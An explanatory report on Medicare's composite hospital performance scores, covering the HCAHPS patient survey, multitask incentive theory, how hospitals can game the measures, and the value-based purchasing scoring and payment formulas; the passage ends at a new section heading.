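# Composite performance scores that combine patient experience with clinical outcomes

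## Why patient surveys were joined to clinical measures

A composite score combines several measures into one number, usually as a weighted average. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme for older people, issues such scores for hospitals, doctors' practices and health plans, and publishes many of them. Some scores also affect payment, and a hospital that does poorly on them can lose part of its Medicare payment. Most of these composites combine patients' reports of their care with figures on deaths, infections, complications and cost. Related measures are grouped into domains, such as patient experience, safety and cost.

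Patient surveys and clinical measures have different gaps. Patients know whether the nurse listened, which billing records don't show, but they can rarely tell whether the surgeon chose the right operation. Combining the two mostly makes sense, but the argument for it depends more on how hospitals respond once a score matters to them than on having more data.

### The survey and the people who answer it

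The Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) is the standard American survey of recently discharged hospital patients. CMS began developing it with another federal agency in 2002, and national use started in October 2006. Before that, according to CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024), many hospitals collected satisfaction data for their own use, but there were no common questions and no national standard for publishing the answers. From July 2007, most acute hospitals had to report HCAHPS results to get their full yearly payment increase, whatever the results were. The results themselves began to affect payment in October 2012, through the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme.

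The current HCAHPS survey, in use since January 2025, has 32 questions. CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 22 about the care itself, three that let patients skip questions that don't apply to them, and seven used for statistical adjustment or reports that Congress requires. Many of the 22 are about how often something happened, such as "During this hospital stay, how often were your room and bathroom kept clean?" (quoted in NRC Health's *Updated HCAHPS Survey Dimensions*, 2024). Two others ask for an overall judgment, one as a rating of the hospital from 0 to 10 and the other as whether the patient would recommend it. HCAHPS thus measures some of both experience and satisfaction, which Friedel, Siegel and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Measuring Patient Experience and Patient Satisfaction*. Experience is what happened and how, while satisfaction also takes in what the patient expected.

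Each month the hospital, or more often a survey company working for it, draws a random sample of eligible patients and contacts them between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave. Eligible patients are adults who spent at least one night in the hospital, had no psychiatric principal diagnosis and left alive, so the survey score does not reflect deaths in the hospital. CMS also excludes people discharged to a hospice or nursing home, prisoners and a few smaller groups. Medicare's main acute hospitals must collect at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters, and a hospital too small for that surveys every eligible patient. CMS's *Summary of HCAHPS Survey Results* (2026) gives a national response rate of 23% for patients discharged between October 2024 and September 2025.

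CMS publishes the answers mainly as "top-box" scores, the percentage of patients who gave the most favourable answer. That answer is "Always" on the how-often questions, 9 or 10 on the rating and "Definitely yes" on the recommendation. In that 2026 table, the average hospital scored 80% for communication with nurses, 72% for the overall rating and 62% for communication about medicines. Scores vary more between individual questions. CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Individual Question Top-Box Scores* (2026) lists 86% for nurses' courtesy and respect and 49% for explaining a new drug's side effects.

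Top-box scoring has an arithmetical consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose better care lifts one patient's rating from 2 to 8. The top-box score does not move. Lift another patient from 8 to 9 and it does. A hospital that wants a higher number therefore gains most from patients who are already nearly delighted, and gains nothing from turning a dreadful stay into a decent one. (The separate HCAHPS star ratings take in the whole range of answers, which softens this.)

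CMS adjusts the scores for the mix of patients and for whether they answered by post, phone or web, but large differences between kinds of hospital remain. According to CMS's *Summary Analyses*, hospitals with 6 to 24 beds averaged 86% for nurse communication and those with more than 500 beds averaged 76%. Some of that gap may be due to better nursing in small hospitals, and some may arise because big referral hospitals are noisier and more confusing for patients, which their managers can do little about.

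### What happens when one measure carries the reward

In this report, gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. A satisfaction score used alone is easy to game. Good manners, a quiet corridor and a well-timed word at discharge cost little and quickly improve patients' answers. Preventing a bloodstream infection costs more, and patients who never get one have nothing to report in a survey.

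*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of why this is a general problem. It opens with the example of paying teachers based on pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. Economic models of the time gave the opponents little support because they included only one task. In a job with several tasks, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

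The algebra is short. An agent (a teacher, a builder, here a hospital) puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another. The payer sees an imperfect measure of each and pays a fixed sum plus *a*₁ for every measured unit of the first and *a*₂ for every measured unit of the second. Effort has a cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The agent raises each kind of effort until the pay for a little more of it equals the cost of a little more:

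*a*₁ = *C*₁ and *a*₂ = *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the extra cost of a bit more effort on the first task and *C*₂ the same for the second. Now suppose an hour is an hour, whichever task it goes to. Then *C*₁ equals *C*₂, and the agent will work on both tasks only if *a*₁ equals *a*₂. If the payer cannot measure the second task, *a*₂ is zero. Any positive *a*₁ then pulls all the effort to the first task, and the only way to keep the second alive is to set *a*₁ to zero too and pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a home-repair contractor whose speed a client can measure and whose care and courtesy the client cannot. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk. It does need one further assumption, that people will do a fair amount of good work without being paid by results, up to some limit. That seems a reasonable thing to believe about nurses.

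Domains also differ in how much effort it takes to improve them. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 staff hours to spend, and the points it gains in a domain grow with the square root of the hours spent there, so early hours bring more than later ones. For *t* hours, the gain is 2√*t* in the survey domain and √*t* in infections, where progress is harder. If the whole reward is on the survey, all 100 hours go there. With equal weights, the hospital does best by giving the survey 80 hours and infections 20. To get an even split, the payer must give infections twice the weight of the survey. Putting weight on infections therefore shifts effort toward them, but equal weights do not produce equal effort, and a designer cannot predict the split without knowing how hard each domain is to improve.

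In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, a payer can get an agent to attend to a neglected task in several ways. It can reward that task as well, as a composite score does. It can cut the reward for the favoured task, so that the agent gives up less by attending to the other one. It can also forbid some of the agent's options. Holmstrom and Milgrom treated such rules as substitutes for pay, most useful where performance is hard to measure.

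The same model also limits the case for counterweights. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes with it. A single hospital has few deaths, and chance moves the number from year to year, so adding a death rate to the score does not justify heavy payment for the survey. Much of what makes a good hospital, such as a correct diagnosis or an honest conversation about a poor prognosis, may also fall outside every domain of the score. Those tasks still earn no payment, and the tasks rewarded by a bigger composite compete with them for the same hours.

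A last piece of the algebra bears on the evidence. For the case where only the first task is measurable, the best rate of pay is

*a*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of doing a little more of each task, *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the noise in the measure, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ show how fast the cost of each task rises. *C*₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more costly, in which case the right pay for the first task falls and can even go below zero. If *C*₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other less costly, so paying for the first is a good way to get more of the second. The right pay therefore depends a great deal on whether kindness and clinical care compete for a hospital's effort or come from the same habits.

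### Whether patients' reports track clinical quality

Hospitals that score well on patient surveys usually score well on clinical measures too. *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States* (Jha, Orav and colleagues, 2008) was the first national analysis of HCAHPS data, and the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, summarized one of the paper's results under the heading "Satisfaction Linked to Clinical Quality".

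Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, matched 2023 survey scores for 1,390 hospitals with the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade, a private A-to-F composite of safety measures. On a five-point scale, the average overall rating was 3.3 at hospitals with an A, 2.8 at those with a C and 1.6 at those with an F, though only seven hospitals had an F. Every other survey measure followed the same trend.

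Then they put all ten survey measures into one model together with hospital size, and most of the pattern dissolved. An extra point on nurse communication went with 54% higher odds of an A, and so did an extra point on willingness to recommend. An extra point on doctor communication went with 25% *lower* odds. The other seven measures had no clear link of their own. Kang and colleagues warn against reading the doctor result as a fact about doctors, since the survey measures overlap so heavily that their separate coefficients can flip sign. They also had no data on how sick the patients were, whether the hospital taught students or who owned it. (They list state effects under their regression table and then, among the limitations, deny having used them, so the exact model is in some doubt.)

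The pattern also appears outside America. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* covers 17 Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2022. Better reported experience went with fewer readmissions (a correlation of −0.33), fewer surgical infections (−0.30) and fewer urinary infections from catheters (−0.39). Correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained. Only the links with fewer catheter infections and shorter stays were clear after the researchers controlled for hospital characteristics and year. Kang and colleagues report that earlier literature reviews found positive associations between patient experience and both safety and effectiveness in several settings, while the size and consistency of the associations vary across individual studies.

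The best-known result on the other side comes from a study of individual patients, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012). Joshua Fenton and colleagues used a national household survey of about 52,000 American adults to compare the quarter who were most satisfied with their doctors with the quarter who were least satisfied. After adjusting for age, illness and earlier use of care, they found that the most satisfied group had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, spent about 9% more on health care and had a 26% higher risk of dying. The data cannot establish why. Doctors may please people by granting requests for tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Alternatively, seriously ill people may see more of their doctors, grow attached to them, and die more often for reasons that the adjustment did not catch.

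These findings are less contradictory than they look. A well-run hospital can have both happier patients and fewer infections, even if patients within any one practice go home content after an unnecessary scan. But all of these studies compare hospitals or people as they are, so they can't establish the sign of *C*₁₂, which describes what a hospital loses or gains elsewhere when it tries to raise its survey score. A correlation produced by good management could disappear once managers start working on the survey directly.

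### Ways to combine the domains

If neither kind of measure can replace the other, designers have to decide how to combine them. The usual method is a weighted average, which multiplies each domain score by its weight and adds the results. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root (the fourth root for four equally weighted domains). Designers can also keep the average and add a floor, which limits the overall score when any domain falls below a minimum.

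Two hypothetical hospitals are scored on four equally weighted domains. Hospital X scores 90, 30, 30 and 90, while Hospital Y scores 60 in all four. The table also shows what X would gain from ten more points in one domain.

| Rule | Hospital X | Hospital Y | X raises a 30 to 40 | X raises a 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 60 | 60 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Geometric mean | about 52 | 60 | +3.9 | +1.4 |
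| Average with a floor of 40 | fails | 60 | still fails | still fails |

The hospitals tie on the average because X's two 90s compensate for its two 30s. Using an average means accepting that thirty points gained on communication fully make up for thirty points lost on infections, which few patients would agree to if asked directly. The average also lets X work on whichever scores are easiest to raise.

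The geometric mean lowers Hospital X's score for uneven performance. One more point in a domain raises the overall score by about the domain's weight times the overall score, divided by the domain's own score, so with equal weights a point at 30 is worth three times as much as a point at 90. In the multitask model, the incentive to improve a domain rises automatically as the hospital neglects it. Strong domains can still partly compensate for weak ones, since X could reach 60 by raising its strong domains if the scale went high enough. However, the score is very sensitive to low values. A zero in any domain makes the whole score zero, and one unlucky year in a noisy domain can sharply lower a small hospital's score.

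A floor is blunter and easier to explain. X fails because two of its domains are under 40, and it passes, with an average of 65, only when both reach 40. Raising a domain from 30 to 39 earns nothing, but raising the last failing domain from 39 to 40 lets the hospital pass. A hospital just short of the floor therefore has a strong reason to find one more point by any available means, and a hospital far below it may stop trying. Once every domain reaches the floor, high scores in some domains can again fully offset lower scores in others.

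CMS's schemes combine patient surveys with clinical measures. Its payment score is essentially a weighted average, with a fifth of the survey domain's points reserved for improving a hospital's weakest survey measure. Its overall hospital star rating now has a cap tied to safety.

### Four kinds of gaming

Providers can raise a composite score in four ways without improving care. These need separate names because a counterbalancing measure does not affect them all in the same way.

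The crudest way to raise survey scores is to influence patients' answers. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) bars staff from wearing buttons that show "Always" or "10", hinting that the hospital will benefit from high marks, offering rewards for taking part, or asking patients survey-like questions before the survey arrives. It also bars posters that say "We want you to recommend us to family and friends". A nurse may still ask "What can we do to improve your care?", because this invites complaints rather than rehearsing survey answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom had this kind of prohibition in mind. It needs enforcement because much of the conduct takes place at the bedside with no one else in the room.

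A hospital breaks no rule by shifting effort to the domain that is easiest to improve. The hospital in the invented example that spent 80 hours on courtesy and 20 on infections did become more courteous. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the composite is for. If it is meant to show the overall quality of care, a rise that comes entirely from one easy domain misleads the reader, even though every figure is true.

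Choosing which measures or patients count changes the denominator. Some schemes let providers pick the measures on which CMS will judge them. For HCAHPS, the hospital supplies the list of discharged patients from which the survey company draws its sample, and CMS requires a count of the patients left off the list and the reasons. A low response rate does not by itself seem to raise a hospital's scores. In the randomised experiment in *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates*, patients got either the 32-question form or one with 59 questions. Fewer patients returned the longer form, but the change in response rate had no effect on scores. This result does not apply to a hospital that leaves particular patients off the list.

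The fourth is altering records. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her performance rating. Hospital staff could do the equivalent by changing a time on a chart, or by entering a diagnosis code that makes a patient look sicker on arrival, so that a death counts less against the hospital.

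Adding clinical measures to a survey reduces the reward for influencing patients' answers, because the survey makes up a smaller share of the total score. With the right weights, it can also draw effort back from the domain that is easiest to improve. But it may increase the incentive to choose what gets counted and to alter records. Patients fill in HCAHPS after they go home, and an outside company usually collects the forms, whereas data on infections, complications and diagnoses come largely from notes and codes that the hospital's own staff write.

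## How Medicare's hospital payment score is built

Congress created Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, the programme that ties HCAHPS results to payment, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It first adjusted payments in federal fiscal year 2013. (A fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.) CMS holds back a small share of each participating hospital's payments, gives the hospital a Total Performance Score from 0 to 100, and pays the money back according to the scores, so some hospitals get back more than they gave up and others get less.

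### The money held back

Medicare pays for most hospital stays by diagnosis. Each patient falls into a diagnosis-related group with a set price, which CMS adjusts for local wages. The deduction applies to this base payment but not to the extra payments for teaching, unusually expensive cases and hospitals with many poor patients. The regulation, eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, set the deduction at 1% for fiscal 2013 and raised it by a quarter of a percentage point a year to 2% in fiscal 2017, where it has stayed.

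CMS must pay out as much as it estimates it will withhold, so the programme neither saves nor costs Medicare money. For fiscal 2027 the pool is about $1.9 billion across 2,448 hospitals, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a hospital finance association's summary of that year's final rule. That averages a little under $800,000 withheld per hospital, from roughly $39 million in base payments.

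The programme excludes the very small rural hospitals known as critical access hospitals, hospitals with too little data, and hospitals that fail to report their quality figures. CMS also excludes any hospital that inspectors cited at least three times in the performance period for putting patients in immediate danger. Excluded hospitals don't face the 2% deduction, according to the *FY 2027 Baseline Measures Report Overview* (2025) from Quality Reporting Center, a CMS contractor, so a hospital with three such citations avoids any penalty under this programme.

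### Points for each measure

CMS scores each measure by comparing a hospital's result in a performance period with two national standards. The achievement threshold is the median hospital's result in an earlier baseline period. The benchmark is the average result of the top tenth of hospitals in that period. For the survey measures in fiscal 2027, the baseline is 2023 and the performance period is 2025. The death rates cover three years, so fiscal 2027 payments depend partly on patients treated in July 2022.

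A hospital at or above the benchmark gets ten points, and one below the threshold gets no achievement points. In between, the formula in the 2011 final rule, as KHA, a state hospital association, summarized it, is

achievement points = 9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5,

which CMS rounds to a whole number from 1 to 9. The hospital also gets a second score for progress against its own past:

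improvement points = 10 × (result − own baseline) / (benchmark − own baseline) − 0.5.

Improvement scores run from 0 to 9, and CMS counts whichever is higher, the achievement score or the improvement score. The improvement score gives a hospital far below the median some incentive to improve. The hospital earns its first improvement point once it has closed about a tenth of the gap between its earlier result and the benchmark.

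For fiscal 2027, the nurse communication threshold is 77.32% and the benchmark is 86.30%. If 81% of a hospital's patients gave the top answers in 2025, its achievement score is 4.19, which rounds to 4. If 74% did in 2023, its improvement score is 5.19, which rounds to 5, and CMS uses the higher score. A hospital with 81% in both years gets only 4, despite having the same 2025 result.

While CMS was writing the rules, a commenter argued that this difference would let strong hospitals do badly for a while and then collect improvement points. CMS replied in the Federal Register (2011) that this would not benefit them, because reaching the benchmark earns ten points and improvement earns at most nine. That is right for hospitals near the benchmark, the ones the commenter had in mind, but the argument is weaker for a middling hospital. The neighbouring hospital with a steady 81% would have earned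 6 points instead of 4 if its 2023 result had been 70%.

The schedule removes most of the advantage a hospital could get from a poor baseline. For survey and infection measures, each year is the performance period for one fiscal year and the baseline for a later one (2026 is the performance period for fiscal 2028 and the baseline for fiscal 2030). A hospital that let its nurse communication score fall from 81% to 70% would lose about four points in the first fiscal year and gain two in the second. But a hospital already below the median may have no points to lose in the first. It seems very unlikely that a hospital would let infections rise on purpose for a few improvement points, but recording infections more thoroughly in the baseline year than in the performance year would have the same effect on the score, and the hospital's own staff do much of the recording.

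CMS scores infections by the ratio of actual infections to the number that federal statisticians predict for a hospital of that size and type. The fiscal 2027 benchmark for every infection measure is zero, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024). A measure counts if the hospital has at least one predicted infection. If a hospital with one predicted infection has a real risk that matches the prediction, and infections occur independently, it has about a 37% chance of having none all year and getting ten points. One infection raises its ratio to 1, which is worse than the median on all the infection measures, so it gets no achievement points. The infection scores of the smallest hospitals in the program therefore depend largely on chance.

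Medicare Spending per Beneficiary adds up what Medicare paid around a hospital stay, including the month after discharge, and compares the total with other hospitals' totals. CMS calculates this measure's threshold and benchmark from the performance period itself, so hospitals can't know their targets until the period ends. Because the threshold is the median for that same period, about half of hospitals must do worse than it. The other measures use the median from an earlier period, which every hospital could in principle beat.

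### The survey domain and the worst dimension

CMS groups the measures into four domains. For clinical outcomes, safety and spending, it divides a hospital's total points by the maximum for the measures that apply to that hospital, then multiplies by 100. The patient experience domain, officially called Person and Community Engagement, is scored differently. Up to 80 of its 100 points come from the survey dimensions, which are single questions or small groups of them. The other 20 are "consistency points", which depend only on the hospital's weakest dimension.

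To find the weakest dimension, CMS works out how far each result lies along the way from the floor, which is the worst hospital's result in the baseline period, to the achievement threshold:

position = (result − floor) / (threshold − floor).

The lowest position sets the consistency score, as CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2012) explains:

consistency points = 20 × lowest position − 0.5,

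with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 20. A hospital at or above the median on every dimension gets all 20. (Despite its name, this floor does not limit the overall score. A hospital below it loses only its consistency points.)

The table applies the fiscal 2027 standards to an invented hospital whose results, apart from nurse communication, did not change between 2023 and 2025.

| Dimension | Floor | Threshold | Benchmark | Hospital's result | Points |
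|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with nurses | 51.40 | 77.32 | 86.30 | 81 (74 in 2023) | 5 |
| Communication with doctors | 51.59 | 77.53 | 86.29 | 80 | 3 |
| Communication about medicines | 35.92 | 58.08 | 70.11 | 60 | 2 |
| Cleanliness and quietness | 38.41 | 63.37 | 77.73 | 58 | 0 |
| Discharge information | 64.47 | 86.02 | 91.48 | 88 | 4 |
| Overall rating | 34.52 | 68.79 | 83.97 | 72 | 2 |

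The points add up to 16 out of 60. CMS multiplies by 8/6 to put them on the 80-point scale, which gives 21.3. The weakest dimension, cleanliness and quietness, is 0.78 of the way from floor to threshold, which earns 15 consistency points. The domain score is the sum, 36.3.

This hospital, which is ordinary on most things and poor on one, gets over 40% of its survey score from consistency points. These points are easy to earn because the scale starts at the score of the worst hospital in the country. A hospital that is nine-tenths of the way from there to the median on all six dimensions, and has not improved, earns nothing on the dimensions themselves but still gets 17.5 consistency points. A hospital at the median on every measure in the programme would score 28 in the survey domain and 10 in each of the others. That does not mean the survey counts for more when CMS ranks hospitals, because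 points that nearly every hospital gets don't separate one from another.

The formula does change where additional effort earns the most points. If the invented hospital raised cleanliness and quietness to 63.4%, just over the median, it would gain five consistency points and two improvement points, or 7.7 domain points after rescaling. The same rise of 5.4 percentage points in the overall rating would add 5.3 domain points. CMS intended this effect. It wrote in 2012 that consistency points show hospitals they should improve every dimension, and that rewarding a whole group of measures encourages wider changes in how a hospital works. In terms of the multitask model, the marginal reward rises for the task the hospital has neglected most. This extra reward ends at the median, so a hospital that is average on every dimension has no such incentive to keep improving its weakest one.

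CMS considered awarding consistency points for clinical measures too. This was difficult because every hospital reports every survey dimension, while the number of clinical measures varies with the patients a hospital treats, and a hospital with more measures has more chances of a bad one. CMS promised in 2012 to consider the idea further, but the fiscal 2027 programme still awards consistency points only for the survey. A hospital with one very bad death rate therefore faces no extra penalty for unevenness, while poor cleanliness alone can lose it up to 20 points on the survey.

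Chance also affects these scores, because a hospital needs only 100 completed surveys to receive a domain score. If a hospital's true overall rating is at the median, 100 answers give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A result that far above the median earns three achievement points, and one that far below it earns none. Small samples also tend to lower the consistency score, because the lowest of six such results is on average worse than the hospital's true result on its weakest dimension.

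### Eight dimensions, then six, then nine

The survey domain started with eight dimensions, including pain management. CMS later dropped pain management amid worry about opioid prescribing and replaced it with care transition, which covers how well staff prepared patients to look after themselves at home. The domain kept eight dimensions through fiscal 2026.

For fiscal 2027 to 2029, CMS scores only the six dimensions in the table above, leaving out care transition and the responsiveness of hospital staff. Both changed in the January 2025 version of the survey, and CMS must publish a measure's results for at least a year before it can start a performance period. It also needs a baseline from the same questions, and the 2023 data predate the change. According to HCAHPS Online's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024), fiscal 2030 will have nine dimensions: communication with nurses, communication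 with doctors, communication about medicines, discharge information, responsiveness of staff, restfulness of the hospital environment, care coordination, the overall rating, and a dimension that combines cleanliness with information about symptoms. The baseline for that year is 2026 and the performance period is 2028.

Leaving out two dimensions for three years makes the survey domain easier for some hospitals. Care transition and responsiveness, the omitted dimensions, had the lowest and third-lowest medians of the eight in fiscal 2026, at 48.55% and 59.56%, according to MHA's *Medicare Quality Programs Reference Guide* (2026). A low median does not in itself lose a hospital points, because CMS compares each result with the median for the same dimension. However, a hospital whose weakest dimension was responsiveness now gets its consistency points from its next weakest. For the three years,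 it also earns nothing under this programme for answering call buttons faster, unless the change improves patients' other answers.

HCAHPS Online's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions to Person and Community Engagement Domain* lists the 13 questions used to score the six dimensions. Nurse communication and doctor communication have three questions each, and the overall rating has one. All dimensions have equal weight, so the overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, counts as much as the three questions about nurses combined. The question about recommending the hospital is not part of the payment score.

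### How the domain weights have moved

In fiscal 2013, twelve measures of clinical process, such as whether a surgical patient got an antibiotic within an hour before the incision, made up 70% of the score, and patient experience made up the other 30%. The table's figures for 2013 to 2017 come from *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

| Fiscal year | Patient experience | Clinical process | Clinical outcomes | Safety | Spending |
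|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 30% | 70% | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 30% | 45% | 25% | – | – |
| 2015 | 30% | 20% | 30% | – | 20% |
| 2016 | 25% | 10% | 40% | – | 25% |
| 2017 | 25% | 5% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 2018–2021 | 25% | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2022–2023 | no total score | | | | |
| 2024–2027 | 25% | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Patient experience has had the steadiest weight in the score, cut only once, from 30% to 25% in fiscal 2016. That same year, clinical process lost ten points, while outcomes gained ten and spending gained five. Over the whole period, process fell from 70% to nothing, and measures of deaths, complications, infections and cost took over its share. Some of the changes in weight came from moving measures between domains. Several moved in fiscal 2017, when safety became a separate domain, so the drop in outcomes from 40% to 25% that year does not mean that CMS cared less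 about results.

GAO describes the weights as reflecting CMS's idea of quality and the depth and maturity of the measures in each domain. Process measures were the mature ones in 2011, so the programme could start with them, but hospitals had little room left to improve on them. CMS excluded ten from the first year because nearly all hospitals already did well on them. Six of the 12 it kept had a benchmark of 100%. On the antibiotic measure, the median was 97.35% and the benchmark 99.98%, so nine points of the scale covered less than three percentage points of performance. Ranking hospitals by differences that small made little sense, and outcome measures were a natural replacement once CMS had the data.

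CMS defended the original 30% weight for patient experience in its 2012 document. It conceded that survey reports are "inherently subjective" but argued that good care requires attention to the patient's experience and that HCAHPS measures this reliably. It did not explain why it chose 30% rather than 20% or 40%. The later move to four equal quarters also looks like a compromise, since incentive theory gives no reason to weight the four domains equally when they differ in noise and in how hard they are to improve.

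In fiscal 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic had distorted the data, CMS gave no hospital a Total Performance Score and paid each one the amount it had withheld. Normal scoring returned in fiscal 2024. The final rule for fiscal 2027, published on August 4, 2026, left the structure in place, and HFMA lists the same four domains. CMS finalised only one change to the programme's measures, which affects five death rates from fiscal 2032 onwards. Each domain counts for 25% of the score, according to the Quality Reporting Center's guide.

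### What one point is worth

The domains have equal weights, but individual measures do not, because some domains have more measures than others. The spending domain has only one in fiscal 2027, although GAO noted in 2017 that CMS had approved more starting in fiscal 2021. The clinical outcomes domain has six (five death rates and one rate of complications after hip and knee replacement), and the safety domain also has six (five for infections and one for sepsis treatment).

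How much a point adds to the Total Performance Score depends on how many points are available in its domain. One point out of ten on the spending measure is 10% of that domain, and the domain counts for a quarter of the total, so the point adds 2.5. One point on a death rate is 1/60 of its domain, so it adds 100/60 × 0.25, or about 0.42. One point on a survey dimension becomes 8/6 of a domain point, so it adds 8/6 × 0.25, or about 0.33.

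| Component in fiscal 2027 | Points available | Value of one point in the total | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per beneficiary | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Each clinical outcome measure | 10 | 0.42 | 4.17 |
| Each safety measure | 10 | 0.42 | 4.17 |
| Each survey dimension | 10 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Consistency points | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |

A hospital can score up to 100 points, with up to 25 from the spending measure, 25 from the six outcome measures together, 25 from the six safety measures together, 20 from the six survey dimensions together and 5 from the consistency points.

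A point on spending is therefore worth as much as six points on a death rate or seven and a half on a survey dimension. A hospital that went from the median to the benchmark on spending would add 22.5 points to its total score. To gain as much from clinical outcomes, it would have to make the same improvement on all five death rates and on joint replacements. This suggests that a finance director would look at spending first, though the table doesn't show how hard each point is to earn, and improving on spending may or may not be easier.

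Changes in the survey have also altered these values even when the domain weight stayed the same. In fiscal 2013, one point on any of the eight dimensions added 0.30 to the total score. By fiscal 2026, with the domain weighted at 25%, it added 0.25. The drop to six dimensions raised that to 0.33, more than in fiscal 2013, when patient experience had its highest weight. If CMS keeps the 80-point scale when it moves to nine dimensions in fiscal 2030, the figure will fall to about 0.22.

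All of this assumes a hospital has every measure. The clinical outcomes and safety domains each require only two, and if a hospital's only clinical outcomes measures are two death rates, each point on either adds 1.25 points to its total score. A hospital missing one domain can still receive a score if it has the other three, and CMS spreads the missing weight over them in proportion. A small hospital with fewer than 100 completed surveys therefore has no patient experience in its score, so its spending measure counts for a third of the total and each point on it adds 3.33. GAO found that this reweighting, together with the large role of spending, helped some hospitals with low quality scores earn bonuses.

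Infections also affect Medicare payments outside this composite. A separate programme cuts payments by 1% for the worst-performing quarter of hospitals on hospital-acquired conditions, and five of its six measures are the same infection measures used in the safety domain. Another programme cuts payments by up to 3% for excess readmissions. Neither uses the patient survey, so patient experience determines a smaller share of the Medicare income at stake across all three programmes than its 25% weight in this composite.

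### From the score to the payment

CMS multiplies each domain score by its weight and adds the results to get the Total Performance Score. It then converts the score to money with what the regulation calls a linear exchange function. Under the rule as it stood before fiscal 2026, the percentage of base payments that a hospital earns back is

earned percentage = 2% × (*T*/100) × *s*,

where *T* is the hospital's score and *s* is a slope that is the same for everyone. CMS picks *s* so that all the payments together use up the pool. The hospital's payment for each patient then changes by the earned percentage minus the 2% withheld.

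The slope can be worked out. Let *A* be the average score, counting each hospital in proportion to its base payments. The pool comes out even only if *s* equals 100/*A*. Putting that back into the formula gives

net change = 2% × (*T*/*A* − 1).

A hospital's payment therefore depends on its score relative to the average. A hospital with a score 50% above the average gains 1%, and one with a score of zero loses the full 2%. If every hospital raised its score by a tenth, no payment would change. So when one hospital raises its score by gaming, the money comes from the others in the pool.

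Suppose the invented hospital has 18 of 60 points in clinical outcomes, 15 of 60 in safety and 2 of 10 in spending. Its scores in those domains are 30, 25 and 20, and with its 36.3 on the survey, its total is 27.8. If the average total is 32, the hospital earns back 1.74% and loses 0.26%, or about $104,000 on base payments of $40 million, which is close to the average hospital's. Each point of the total is worth $25,000 to it. One more point is therefore worth $62,500 on the spending measure, about $10,400 on a death rate and about $8,300 on a survey dimension. Raising cleanliness and quietness to the median would bring in about $48,000, which may or may not cover the cost of extra cleaners.

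HFMA reports an estimate, based on the previous year's scores, that 51.7% of hospitals will gain in fiscal 2027 and 48.3% will lose, with an average change of +0.132%. Total gains must equal total losses in dollars, so a positive average implies that hospitals with smaller Medicare payments tend to do better. The factors in the final rule are only proxies, and the actual ones follow in the autumn, according to CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026).

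CMS made payment rise in a straight line with the score, partly for simplicity and partly to give every hospital the same reward for one more point. Because the pool of money is fixed, a steeper reward for the worst performers would have meant a flatter one for the best. The 2010 law forbids CMS to set a minimum performance standard when it calculates a hospital's score, so CMS could not fail a hospital for one bad domain. A hospital can therefore make up for a bad result on infections with better results in other domains.

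The formula in the regulation now differs slightly from the one above because of a change that CMS adopted and then withdrew. A 2023 rule created a health equity adjustment to start in fiscal 2026. It would have given up to ten bonus points to hospitals that scored well while treating many low-income patients covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, raising the maximum score to 110. The final rule for fiscal 2026 removed the adjustment before it affected any payments, according to the American Hospital Association. In the eCFR text as of August 2026, the maximum score is again 100, but the payment formula still divides the score by 110. The larger divisor doesn't reduce payments, because CMS sets a steeper slope to use up the pool.

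## What happened to survey scores, deaths and pain treatment

Hospital Value-Based Purchasing started at the same time for almost every general hospital other than the smallest rural ones, so nobody could run a trial of it. Researchers instead compared how results changed over the same years in hospitals under the policy and in hospitals where the payments did not apply or applied less. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, estimates the policy's effect by subtracting the change in the comparison hospitals from the change in the hospitals under the policy. The estimate's reliability depends on the choice of comparison group.

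### Survey scores rose faster before the payments

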